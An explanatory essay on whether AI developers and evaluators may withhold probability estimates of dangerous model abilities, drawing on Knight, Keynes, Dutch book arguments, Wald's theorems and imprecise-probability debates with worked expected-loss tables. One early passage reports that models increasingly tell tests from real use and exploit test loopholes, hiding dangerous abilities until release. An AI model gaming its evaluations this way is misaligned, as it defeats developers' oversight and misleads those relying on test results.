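# Whether it is defensible to withhold probability estimates when AI deployment decisions cannot wait

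## What it means to abstain from a forecast

A company that has trained a general-purpose AI model, one that can write, program and answer questions across many fields, must decide whether to release it with ordinary safeguards, release it with stronger ones, or hold it back. It first runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. Some check for dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, but the results are often inconclusive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out such help. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 was one such case. Testing has also become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous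 ability can go undetected until after release.

Every option has effects. Releasing a model may make a dangerous tool available to anyone who wants it. Stronger safeguards cost money and turn away some legitimate users. Holding the model back prevents whatever good it would have done, and Bengio and colleagues point to healthcare, scientific research and education as fields where such systems already help. Governments that must regulate on the same thin evidence face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

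Before deciding whether to deploy an AI system, should people estimate the probability that it has a dangerous ability? To abstain is to decline to form, state or act on a probability. Some prominent figures in AI have declined, in different ways, to give one for the technology's gravest risks.

### Degrees of belief and expected loss

A forecast is a probability, or a range of probabilities, that someone states for a future or not yet observed fact. A finished model either has a given ability or lacks it, so the probability that it has the ability measures how strongly someone believes it does, on a scale from 0 to 1, and not a chance process inside the model. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence. On the standard Bayesian view, as Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis describe it in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a person's credences should fit a probability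 function that gives one precise value to each proposition the person has considered.

Credences enter decisions through expected loss. An option's expected loss is the sum of its losses in each possible case, each multiplied by the probability of that case. An option with a 2% chance of losing 500 and no loss otherwise has an expected loss of 0.02 × 500, or 10. The usual rule is to pick the option with the lowest expected loss. This requires both probabilities and losses, and people can dispute or refuse to give either.

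### Risk and deep uncertainty

The oldest reason for withholding probabilities is that nobody can calculate them for some questions. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, as a fire insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists, usually because the situation is close to unique. The release of a new AI model seems to be a case of uncertainty, since there is no large set of earlier releases of the same model to count.

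Knight thought that people in this position still form probabilities. They turn their opinions into the form "a successes in b trials" and feel towards the result as they would towards any other odds. For a single case, he saw "no difference for conduct" between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. But he thought hardly any case stands entirely alone, because most people face many decisions over a lifetime and errors in some offset errors in others. The exception was a decision with one's whole fortune or life at stake. On that reasoning, the lack of measured odds should matter least to conduct where the possible loss is ruinous, which is awkward for anyone who cites Knight as a reason to leave probabilities out of catastrophic decisions.

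Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew a similar line. He counted as uncertain the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and the weather was only moderately so. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability in the uncertain cases: "We simply do not know." But he immediately added that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had multiplied each advantage and disadvantage by its probability and summed the results.

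Keynes meant this as an unflattering description of how people behave. When they cannot calculate the probabilities, he wrote, they assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants, they take existing opinion to be correct, and they copy the majority. He called this foundation flimsy and expected judgements based on it to shift suddenly and violently. An AI developer who presumes that the next model will be about as safe as the last is relying on the first of these conventions. Those who withhold estimates can therefore cite Keynes's denial that a respectable number is available, while their critics can cite his account of what people tend to rely on without one.

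Later writers use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes that matter. Knight and Keynes put less stress on disagreement, which is conspicuous in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviewed attempts to predict when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. It found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Too few of the field's forecasts have come true or failed for anyone to check easily whose judgement deserves more weight.

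### Four ways of abstaining

A person can abstain from a forecast in four ways. She can form no credence, form one but keep it to herself, give a range and decline to narrow it, or publish a number but refuse to let it settle the decision. Most public examples concern human extinction caused by AI, a far larger question than whether one model has one ability, but people abstain in the same ways on both.

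Forming no credence is the most complete of the four kinds of abstention. A safety lead asked for the chance that a new model could help a novice grow a pathogen might sincerely answer that the tests support no number. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has taken this position on catastrophe from AI. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he told another podcast that it was "nonsense to put a probability on it" because leading scientists disagree, though he insisted that the risk is not zero. But a risk that is not zero could be one in a million or nine in ten, and those would call for very different decisions.

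People can act without a credence, at least for a while. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he does not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes are so high. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. This calculation uses only the supposed change in probability, so the result is the same whether the risk starts at 2% or at 40%. That may be enough for deciding whether to help reduce a risk, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to consider the level of risk as well, because it has to compare the danger with the downsides of avoiding it.

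Keeping a credence private is different from abstaining, though the two can look identical from outside. Suppose a developer's risk team settles on a probability of 4% in an internal memo, and the company tells the public only that its tests were inconclusive. The company has a number and may well be using it. Clear real cases are hard to find because the evidence is private, but Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, comes close to one. *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (TMZ, 2026) reported that he called the odds "very low" but would not give a figure or a range, and that he said anyone who could name an exact number must be better at statistics or prediction than he is. Calling the odds "very low" suggests that he has some credence, although his remark about statistics suggests that he has none to disclose.

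Six weeks later, Altman said that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, and that even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade would be unacceptable (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026). The two remarks are consistent, because a person can say how much risk he would refuse without saying how much he thinks there is. But such a limit cannot guide a decision until somebody judges whether the risk exceeds it.

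Giving only a range says more than giving no estimate. A developer might put the chance that its model has a dangerous ability between 1% and 15% without being more specific. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports that Elon Musk puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% to 20% and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts it at 10% to 25%. She writes that Musk's figure has "hovered" between its two ends, which may describe a single number that changed over the years. A range can also be a rounded guess. The range is itself the belief only when the speaker thinks the evidence rules out values outside it and does not favour any one value within it.

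The last way of abstaining is to publish the number but not base the decision on it. A company might announce a 5% chance that its model is dangerous and still apply its strictest safeguards, because its policy requires them whenever tests are inconclusive. Sarma and colleagues recommend something close to this to governments. They report many forecasts, but advise planners to use them to build scenarios rather than as "point estimates to optimize around". They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack like that of 11 September 2001 even if they think another one is unlikely.

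People can easily infer this kind of abstention where there may be none. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) described the public's alarm on learning that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more, and the resulting question of why anyone would then build it. The builders may be ignoring their own estimates, or they may think the technology will arrive whether or not they take part, so that stopping would barely change the odds. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

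An argument for one of these positions may not support the others. Having no evidence on a question is a reason to form no credence, but it doesn't justify a company in hiding a credence it has already formed. The worry that journalists or politicians will misuse a published figure is a reason to keep it private, but the company can still use it to make decisions internally. Someone who thinks the evidence is too coarse for a single number has reason to give a range instead, which is still a forecast. And someone who thinks fairness or legal duty should override a calculation can still support publishing its exact result.

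### Ignorance, low confidence and fifty per cent

Abstaining from a forecast is one of several ways to respond to a lack of evidence. Another is to apply what Keynes named the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. Martin (2025) notes in *Possibilistic inferential models* that critics, including Keynes, have attacked the principle heavily. One familiar problem is that the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. If they are "dangerous" and "harmless", an AI model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If they are "dangerous in biology", "dangerous in computer security" and "harmless", treated as mutually exclusive, the chance rises to two thirds without any new evidence. Martin instead expresses complete ignorance with the answer "between 0 and 1". He thinks such ignorance is rare in practice,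 and a company that has spent weeks testing its model would presumably have some evidence.

Someone who gives a probability with low confidence has not abstained, because low confidence means only that little evidence supports the number. Radzvilas and colleagues illustrate this with an oddly shaped object that can land on side A or side B. Someone who knows nothing about the object may give A a credence of 50%. If a trusted friend then reports that the object landed on A in half of 500 earlier games, the credence stays at 50%, but the evidence for it is far better.

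A sincere forecast of 50% is a strong claim. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) disclaims precision and says that the figure reflects unresolved fundamental debates, but he also uses it to argue that AI development should pause now. Hassabis starts from much the same observation, that experts disagree, but concludes that no number makes sense and abstains.

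### A worked example

Let p be the probability that a finished model has a certain dangerous ability. The developer has three options, and the loss from each depends on whether the model has the ability. The figures are invented and in arbitrary units, with zero loss for the best case, an ordinary release of a harmless model.

| Option | Loss if the model lacks the ability | Loss if the model has it | Expected loss |
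|---|---|---|---|
| Release with ordinary safeguards | 0 | 1000 | 1000p |
| Release with stronger safeguards | 10 | 110 | 10 + 100p |
| Hold the model back | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Stronger safeguards cost 10 in either case, and they prevent nine tenths of the harm, which leaves 100 of the original 1000. Holding the model back costs 40 in forgone benefits whatever the truth is. Since the model lacks the ability with probability 1 − p, the expected losses follow directly:

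- Ordinary safeguards: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 1000 = 1000p
- Stronger safeguards: (1 − p) × 10 + p × 110 = 10 + 100p
- Holding back: (1 − p) × 40 + p × 40 = 40

At p = 0.05 the three expected losses are 50, 15 and 40, so stronger safeguards are the best option. There is a 95% chance that the model is harmless, and a developer who planned only for that case would choose the ordinary release. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns governments against planning this way, because under deep uncertainty a plan has to account for the range of forecasts rather than only the most likely one. That is a sound objection to betting on the most likely case, but it does not apply to comparing expected losses, which already include the unlikely case.

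At p = 0.5 the figures are 500 for the ordinary release, 60 for the stronger safeguards and 40 for holding back, so the developer should hold the model back, and "fifty-fifty" is not a neutral answer. A developer with no credence can fill in the last column only for holding back. One who will say only "between 1% and 15%" gets 10 to 150 for the ordinary release and 11 to 25 for the stronger safeguards, and needs a further rule to choose between them. In the betting games that Radzvilas and colleagues simulated, a player could decline to bet and receive exactly zero. The developer's nearest equivalent is holding back, which carries a loss of 40.

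The example simplifies a good deal. Real abilities come in degrees, and a model that stays inside the company can still do harm if someone steals it or misuses it there. People can also dispute the losses, and no test of the model could settle that dispute. Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable. Anyone who means that literally, about a danger that could end humanity, will not enter a finite loss in the table, and then any p above zero rules out an option that leaves the danger open. Smaller differences matter too. Sarma and colleagues observe that two people who accept the same forecast may still decide differently, such as a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security against innovation. Suppose that both put p at 0.05. If the capitalist puts the loss from holding back at 40 and the official puts it at 12, the capitalist will release the model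 with stronger safeguards, at an expected loss of 15, and the official will hold it back.

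## Whether every decision already contains a probability

The official and the venture capitalist could compare expected losses because both had a figure for p. A developer who refuses to give one still has to pick one of the three options. Many defenders of forecasting reply that her choice commits her to a probability anyway, and that she would do better to say so. Their argument has four steps:

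1. One of the options will happen, whether or not anybody states a probability.
2. Given the losses, each option is the best one only for certain values of p.
3. Whoever chooses an option therefore acts as if p had one of those values.
4. She should therefore state that assumption, so that other people can criticise it.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks she can avoid guessing by not stating p, but it proves less than its defenders often conclude from it.

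### Break-even probabilities

A break-even probability is the value of p at which two options have the same expected loss. In the worked example, the ordinary release and stronger safeguards break even when 1000p = 10 + 100p, which gives a p of 1/90, or about 1.1%. Stronger safeguards and holding back break even when 10 + 100p = 40, which gives 30%. The ordinary release is therefore best below 1.1%, stronger safeguards are best between 1.1% and 30%, and holding back is best above 30%. Two people who disagree about p need to settle the disagreement only if their estimates favor different options, as 0.5% and 2% do. Estimates of 5% and 20% both favor stronger safeguards.

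Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, made a similar calculation for a passage in Plato. Socrates admits that he cannot be sure inquiry ever leads to knowledge, but insists that people are better off inquiring. Jeffrey set the value of knowledge at 1000, against a small loss from wasted effort, and found that inquiry was worthwhile even if its chance of success was only 0.001.

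Break-even probabilities depend on the available options. If the developer had no stronger safeguards, she would compare 1000p with 40, and the ordinary release would be best for p up to 4%. The same release therefore implies a lower p when a company has stronger safeguards available but doesn't use them.

Some options are not best at any value of p. Suppose the stronger safeguards cost 35 and prevented only half the harm, for an expected loss of 35 + 500p. They would beat the ordinary release only above 7% and holding back only below 1%, so they would never be the best option. A committee might still choose them as a compromise between members who want to release the model and members who want to hold it back, and nobody could infer a value of p from that choice. Safeguards that cost nothing would be at least as good as an ordinary release at every p, so nobody could infer anything about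 p from their adoption either.

### Forced actions and unforced beliefs

If the list of options is complete, one of them will happen. Deciding later means holding the model back for now, and that delay has losses, as every other option does. Delay can still feel like not choosing, partly because of status-quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever is already in place.

Two Victorian essays differ on what a person should believe in such a situation. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in a ship he knows is old and has often needed repairs. The owner talks himself out of his doubts, and he collects the insurance money when the ship sinks. Clifford thought he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely, because he had no right to be confident on the evidence he had. Clifford's rule was that it is always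 wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Someone who declines to give a probability because the tests support none is applying a version of this rule to degrees of belief.

William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that some options are forced, meaning that a person cannot avoid choosing one of the alternatives. Choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because a person can stay at home, but choosing between accepting a truth and going without it is forced. James held that a person may let her feelings decide when an option is forced and momentous, both answers are live possibilities for her, and evidence cannot settle the matter. He thought that leaving the question open was also a decision based on feeling and carried the same risk of missing the truth.

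A release decision is forced and momentous in James's sense, but it forces a developer only to act, whereas James was defending a right to believe. Clifford had already written that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief, because acting is how they get better evidence. Jeffrey similarly reads the "faith" in Socrates' argument and in Pascal's wager as commitment to a line of action that would be useless or harmful if the thesis were false.

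So James gives no reason to invent a credence. Clifford's example also gives no reason to think that withholding one is enough, because the emigrants would have been in the same danger if the shipowner had suspended judgement and let them sail.

### What a choice shows about the chooser

Suppose a developer wants to minimize expected loss and accepts the figures in the example. If she releases the model with ordinary safeguards, an observer can infer that she treats p as below 1.1%, but not whether she puts it at one in a hundred or one in a billion. If she adds the stronger safeguards, the observer can infer only that she treats p as between 1.1% and 30%.

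She does not need an exact value for p to get this far. If she says only that p is between 5% and 20%, stronger safeguards are best across that whole range. The argument therefore does not support the idea that every decision-maker has, or needs, a precise credence. But to defend her choice by its expected loss, she does need to judge whether p is above or below each break-even probability, and that judgment is already a rough forecast.

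Even the inequality depends on losses that the observer may not know. Let L be the harm from an ordinary release of a dangerous model, and suppose as before that stronger safeguards cost 10 and prevent nine tenths of that harm. They are worth having when 0.9 × L × p is greater than 10. The break-even probability is therefore 11% if L is 100, 1.1% if L is 1000, and 0.11% if L is 10,000. If a developer skips the safeguards, an observer can't tell from that choice alone whether she thinks the ability is very unlikely or thinks criminals could do little with it.

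She may also not be comparing expected losses. A company whose own policy requires it to add safeguards will add them whether p is 0.1% or 20%, and an official may block a release because the law requires it. An observer could not infer a probability from either choice. If the people who wrote the rule chose it for its results, it is fair to ask what probabilities they had in mind. But some rules rest on a duty, such as not exposing people to a danger without their consent, and these may have no break-even probability behind them.

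Philosophers also distinguish believing a claim, which is thinking it true, from accepting it, which is using it as a premise in deciding what to do, perhaps for one purpose only. An engineer who designs a bridge as if every lane were full of lorries accepts that premise without believing it. L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman developed this distinction around 1990, and Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) applies it to probabilities. Lennertz considers someone whose credence in rain tomorrow spans 10% to 80% and who is offered a bet that wins $15 if the day is dry and loses $10 if it rains. The bet is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%. (Adam Elga's objection to such ranges pairs this bet with its reverse.) Drawing on work by Sarah Moss, Lennertz argues that she accepts a precise probability for the purpose of deciding about the bet, while her credence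 still spans 10% to 80%.

A developer can therefore act as if p were below 1.1% without believing it, and critics who accuse her of hiding a credence may be wrong. She should still give them a reason for accepting that premise. The bridge engineer can easily justify assuming full lanes because that assumption errs on the side of safety, whereas assuming that p is below 1.1% errs on the side of danger.

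Acceptance can also vary with the purpose. A company might plan its launch as if p were below 1.1% and, in the same week, ask a government for security funding on the basis that p is above 30%. Outsiders could spot the mismatch much more easily if the company had to write both figures down.

### The sure-loss argument

Some defenders of probability make the stronger claim that a rational person's degrees of belief must behave like probabilities, because otherwise she could accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Frank Ramsey sketched the argument in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. The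 tickets cost her $1.02 and exactly one pays, so she loses 2 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek separates the mathematics from the philosophy. Two theorems together establish that betting prices allow a sure loss if and only if they break the laws of probability. To draw a conclusion about belief, one must also assume that people's credences match their betting prices and that exposure to a sure loss is irrational. Hájek gives several reasons for doubt. A person who anticipates the bookmaker's scheme can refuse the bets. She may also value two bets together differently from the sum of their separate values, for example when she needs both prizes to cover her bus fare.

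Ramsey's own version is harder to answer, because he treated the loss as a symptom of inconsistent choice. Someone with incoherent prices would choose differently depending on how other people described her options. But in the passage that Hájek quotes, Ramsey is discussing "any definite set of degrees of belief", and the abstainer claims not to have one.

De Finetti's procedure does not allow her that position. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* explains that she must announce one price for each bet and then buy or sell at that price, whichever her opponent demands. If she names €0.70 for a ticket that pays €1, she must be willing either to buy it or to sell it for €0.70. C. A. B. Smith and Peter Williams independently proposed letting her name two prices. She might buy at €0.30 or less, sell at €0.70 or more, and do neither in between. She must still avoid sure losses,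 but she may pass up a sure gain. According to Vicig and Seidenfeld's *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (2011), de Finetti's few remarks on such theories were mostly critical, but he knew the theories only in an undeveloped state.

Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, shows that requiring a very cautious person to take one side of every bet can guarantee that she loses money. An urn holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. She will pay nothing for a bet on yellow and nothing for a bet on blue. If she must always take one side, she will have to pay as much as 90p for a £1 bet against yellow and the same for one against blue. If she also buys a £1 bet against red at 60p, she has spent £2.40. Exactly two of the three bets will win, so she gets £2 back and loses 40p. Bradley blames this loss on the requirement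 to take a side. She avoided betting on yellow because she had little evidence about it, and a lack of evidence for yellow is not evidence against it.

He grants that someone who really had to take a side on every bet would need to obey the laws of probability or face a sure loss, but he denies that her forced choices would measure her beliefs. If she could bet only at prices of 0 or 1, she would look certain about everything. A choice between three ways of handling a model measures beliefs almost as crudely.

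This reply works well as a defence of having no single credence, but it is less helpful to the developer, who, unlike the bettor, cannot decline to choose without consequences. The sure-loss argument doesn't help her much either, because it allows p to be 0.1% or 60%, as long as p and the probability of harmlessness add up to 100%. Neither the reply nor the argument determines which option she should choose.

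### Wald's theorem

Defenders of forecasting sometimes appeal to a result by the statistician Abraham Wald about plans for responding to evidence. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of models with the dangerous ability and 10% of those without it. The developer can decide in advance how to respond to an alarm or to its absence. The table omits the option of holding back, for brevity.

| Plan | Expected loss if the model lacks the ability | Expected loss if the model has it |
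|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release whatever the result | 0 | 1000 |
| Stronger safeguards only after an alarm | 1 | 288 |
| Stronger safeguards only if there is no alarm | 9 | 822 |
| Stronger safeguards whatever the result | 10 | 110 |

The figure of 288, for example, is 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 1000. Adding safeguards only when the test is quiet does worse in both columns than doing the reverse. Statisticians say the better plan dominates the worse one. They call a plan admissible if no other plan, including one that chooses at random among the rest, dominates it.

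Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) proved that, under weak conditions, for any plan there is another that does at least as well whatever the truth is and minimises expected loss for some assignment of probabilities. Rougier's *Statistical Decision Theory* (2017) gives a simpler version for a finite number of possible truths, in which a plan is admissible if and only if it minimises expected loss for some assignment that gives every possibility a positive probability. Adding safeguards only after an alarm is best if p, before the test, is between about 0.14% and 4.8%, and the perverse plan is not best for any p.

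So a developer with an admissible plan acts as some forecaster would. The theorem does not establish that she holds that forecaster's credence, or that the credence is sensible. Choosing an ordinary release whatever the result is also admissible, because it is the best plan for anyone who starts with p below 0.14%, and it remains admissible however much other evidence of danger there is. She also does not need a probability to reject the perverse plan, since she can see from the table that another plan beats it.

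Rougier warns that an admissible plan need not dominate an inadmissible one. If the model is dangerous, for example, the perverse plan has a loss of 822, compared with 1000 for choosing an ordinary release whatever the result. Statisticians still widely use maximum likelihood estimation, a way of fitting models to data, even though Charles Stein showed that another method dominates it in some problems.

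Wald also offered a rule for people who have no probabilities, which is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Among the original three options, that is holding back, whose worst loss is 40, compared with 110 and 1000 for the other two. Jeffrey recounts Wald's proof that, under weak conditions, following this rule amounts to minimising expected loss for the least favourable probabilities. In the example, those are any p of 30% or more. Jeffrey thought the rule too pessimistic for general use because it treats nature as an opponent who knows what each person fears. He accepted that some decisions call for that much caution, but regretted that nobody had explained which ones.

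### What an expert should report

A developer who has acted without a credence cannot honestly publish one, but she can publish her losses and the break-even probabilities that follow from them. She can then say that the ordinary release is right only if p is below 1.1%, and critics can attack the losses or argue that p is higher. This meets most of the demand for openness without requiring her to believe anything about p. Her position is awkward, though, if she has chosen the ordinary release and will not say that p is below 1.1%.

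The experts who test the model have a different job, and philosophers of science have long argued about where that job ends. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Because no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, he argued, they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

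An evaluator who reports that a model "poses no serious risk", without giving a number, has made the kind of judgement Rudner describes. She has decided how sure she needs to be, based partly on how bad she thinks it would be to be wrong. Rudner thought that scientists who make such judgements without noticing leave "an essential aspect of scientific method scientifically out of control".

Jeffrey drew nearly the opposite lesson. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a judgement about how bad a mistake would be, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can't suit both of them, but if scientists report the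 probability that the batch is safe, each can decide whether it is high enough.

The same holds for AI models. Suppose one company will offer a model to the public, with the losses in the worked example. Another will use it only on a closed network, where a dangerous ability would do harm of 50 instead of 1000. If stronger safeguards again cost 10 and prevent nine tenths of the harm, the second company breaks even when 50p = 10 + 5p, at about 22%. If p is 5%, the stronger safeguards are justified for the public release but not for the closed network, so an evaluator who gives both companies the same verdict makes the wrong decision for one of them.

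Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that it is p, which takes another judgement about how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that sort either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest his view faced and admitted that its difficulties might be fatal. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks Rudner's critics were partly right but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because public decisions differ from private ones. An evaluator whose own credence is 3.2% still has to decide whether to write "3.2%", "under 5%" or "low" in a report for ministers, and it would be odd if the consequences of their misreading her played no part in that choice.

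On Rudner's argument, an expert who gives no number has still had a part in the decision, and she should at least say how sure she required herself to be. On Jeffrey's account, she has not done her part of the work. Both arguments are strongest against an expert who has a credence but gives a verdict instead, and weaker against one who sincerely has no credence. Jeffrey noted that the most influential statisticians of his day thought that in many cases no numerical probability could be justified.

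Even that expert can report how often the test raises an alarm for models with the ability and for models without it, which requires no opinion about p. Those rates are hard to establish when models can tell tests from real use, but if she has them, other people can supply their own value of p. With the rates used above, someone who started at 5% and then saw no alarm would end at 0.05 × 0.2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 1.2%, and would narrowly favour the stronger safeguards. Someone who started at 2% would end at about 0.45% and choose the ordinary release.

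## Ranges of probability in place of a single number

Two people who start at 5% and 2% can see the same test result and still choose different releases. A developer with no good reason to prefer either starting point could let her credence be a range that includes both, along with every other value her evidence leaves open.

### Credal sets

The formal version of this idea is the credal set, which *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) defines as a set of probability distributions over the possible outcomes. An event's lower probability is its smallest probability under any distribution in the set, and its upper probability is its largest. If the probability that the developer's model has the dangerous ability ranges from 1% to 15% across her set, then its lower probability is 1% and its upper probability is 15%. The lower and upper probabilities that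 the model lacks the ability are 85% and 99%, because the two outcomes' probabilities add up to 100% in each distribution.

Many authors also require the set to be convex, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) does. A set is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member. If one expert says 1% and another says 15%, a convex set built from their views also contains 5%, which neither expert believes.

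A set of probability functions can hold more information than a list of ranges. In Bradley's urn, 70 of the 100 marbles are yellow or blue. The probability of drawing yellow can be anything from 0 to 70%, and so can the probability of drawing blue, but the two add up to 70% in every function in the set, which the two ranges alone don't show.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, compares a person's set of probabilities to a committee that decides by unanimous vote. If every member puts a claim above 50%, the person thinks it more likely than not. If the members split, she has no settled view on that point and needs a further rule before she can act.

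A developer who thinks the chance is 5%, but expects that another week of thought could move her estimate anywhere between 1% and 15%, still has a single credence. Her range is an error bar around a best guess, which is different from a range used in place of a single number.

### Evidence that favours no number

Suppose a coin comes from a factory that can make coins of any bias, and nobody knows the bias of this one. Most people would put the chance of heads at 50%. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Carr quotes, thinks the evidence doesn't support that. One way to reach 50% is to treat every bias as equally likely. Then in 100 tosses every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the chance of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101, or about 16.8%. That is slightly more than the one-in-six chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Someone who accepts this reasoning has to call it a mistake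 to bet $100 on the die instead of on fewer than 17 heads. Joyce doubts that anyone knows enough about the coin to say so. He would use a range that includes every bias the evidence allows, which here may be everything from 0 to 1.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the other standard example. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and the problem is to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. There are no statistics on what such people carry, and the possibilities have no obvious symmetry. Elga contrasts this with the question of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, where there is also almost no evidence but 50% is clearly right. For the bag, a range such as 10% to 80% seems more natural than any single number. More computing power would not help,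 because the evidence is too unspecific for even a perfect reasoner to derive a number from it.

Many specialists hold this view, although Elga sets it out in order to attack it. Peter Walley, who wrote a standard book on imprecise probability, thought that scarce evidence should leave beliefs indeterminate. A range also shows how much evidence lies behind a credence, which a single number does not. For Radzvilas and colleagues' oddly shaped object, the range would be wide for someone who knows nothing and narrow for someone who has heard about the 500 earlier games.

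Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, argues that almost everyone already accepts some imprecision in probabilities. If a friend put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847, most people would think she was being silly. She could defend her last five digits with the usual arguments for precise credences: people who give more decimals do better on average, leaving them out throws away information, and refusing to guess them is giving up. Few people would be persuaded. Clifton concludes that the arguments against imprecision in principle fail, and that the only remaining question is how much imprecision each case calls for.

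Readers of the essay replied that an ideal reasoner might still have exact probabilities, and that hardly any decision depends on whether the chance of rain is 0.5 or 0.50496847. The second reply is fair for rain, but rounding can change other decisions. In the worked example, the ordinary release is best at a probability of 0.9% and stronger safeguards are best at 1.3%, and it is hard to imagine a test of a new model that could distinguish the two.

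*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) uses the example of a campaign to pause AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might hand the lead to less careful developers. Someone who has weighed many such considerations may be unable to say that a pause is more likely to lower the risk of catastrophe than to raise it, without thinking the two equally likely. DiGiovanni separates these two states of mind by considering a small amount of new evidence. An open letter in favour of a pause had nearly 34,000 signatures. If it reached 40,000, someone who had thought the two outcomes exactly equally likely should lean slightly towards a pause. Someone with a wide range of probabilities would shift the whole range a little and still be unable to say which outcome is more likely.

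The best practical argument for precise probabilities is the record of superforecasters, the top performers in forecasting tournaments. They give precise probabilities on murky geopolitical questions and do clearly better than chance, so giving wide ranges instead would presumably lose information. DiGiovanni accepts much of this, but doubts that success in geopolitics carries over to questions where nobody has a record, and points out that it doesn't support precision beyond a couple of decimal places. Both points seem right for the long-run effects of AI, which are DiGiovanni's main concern. Whether one model can help a novice grow a pathogen is a narrower question, and experts who have tested the model may be closer to the superforecasters' position than to that of someone guessing what comes out of the bag.

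### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that nobody can explain how someone with a range of probabilities ought to act. He imagines offering her two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other. Bet A, the one in Lennertz's example, loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. She knows in advance that she will be offered both, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about the weather between the two offers.

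If her credence in rain is x, bet A has an expected gain of 15 − 25x and bet B has an expected gain of 25x − 10. Bet A is therefore worth taking if x is below 60%, and bet B if x is above 40%.

| Credence in rain | Expected gain from A alone | Expected gain from B alone | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

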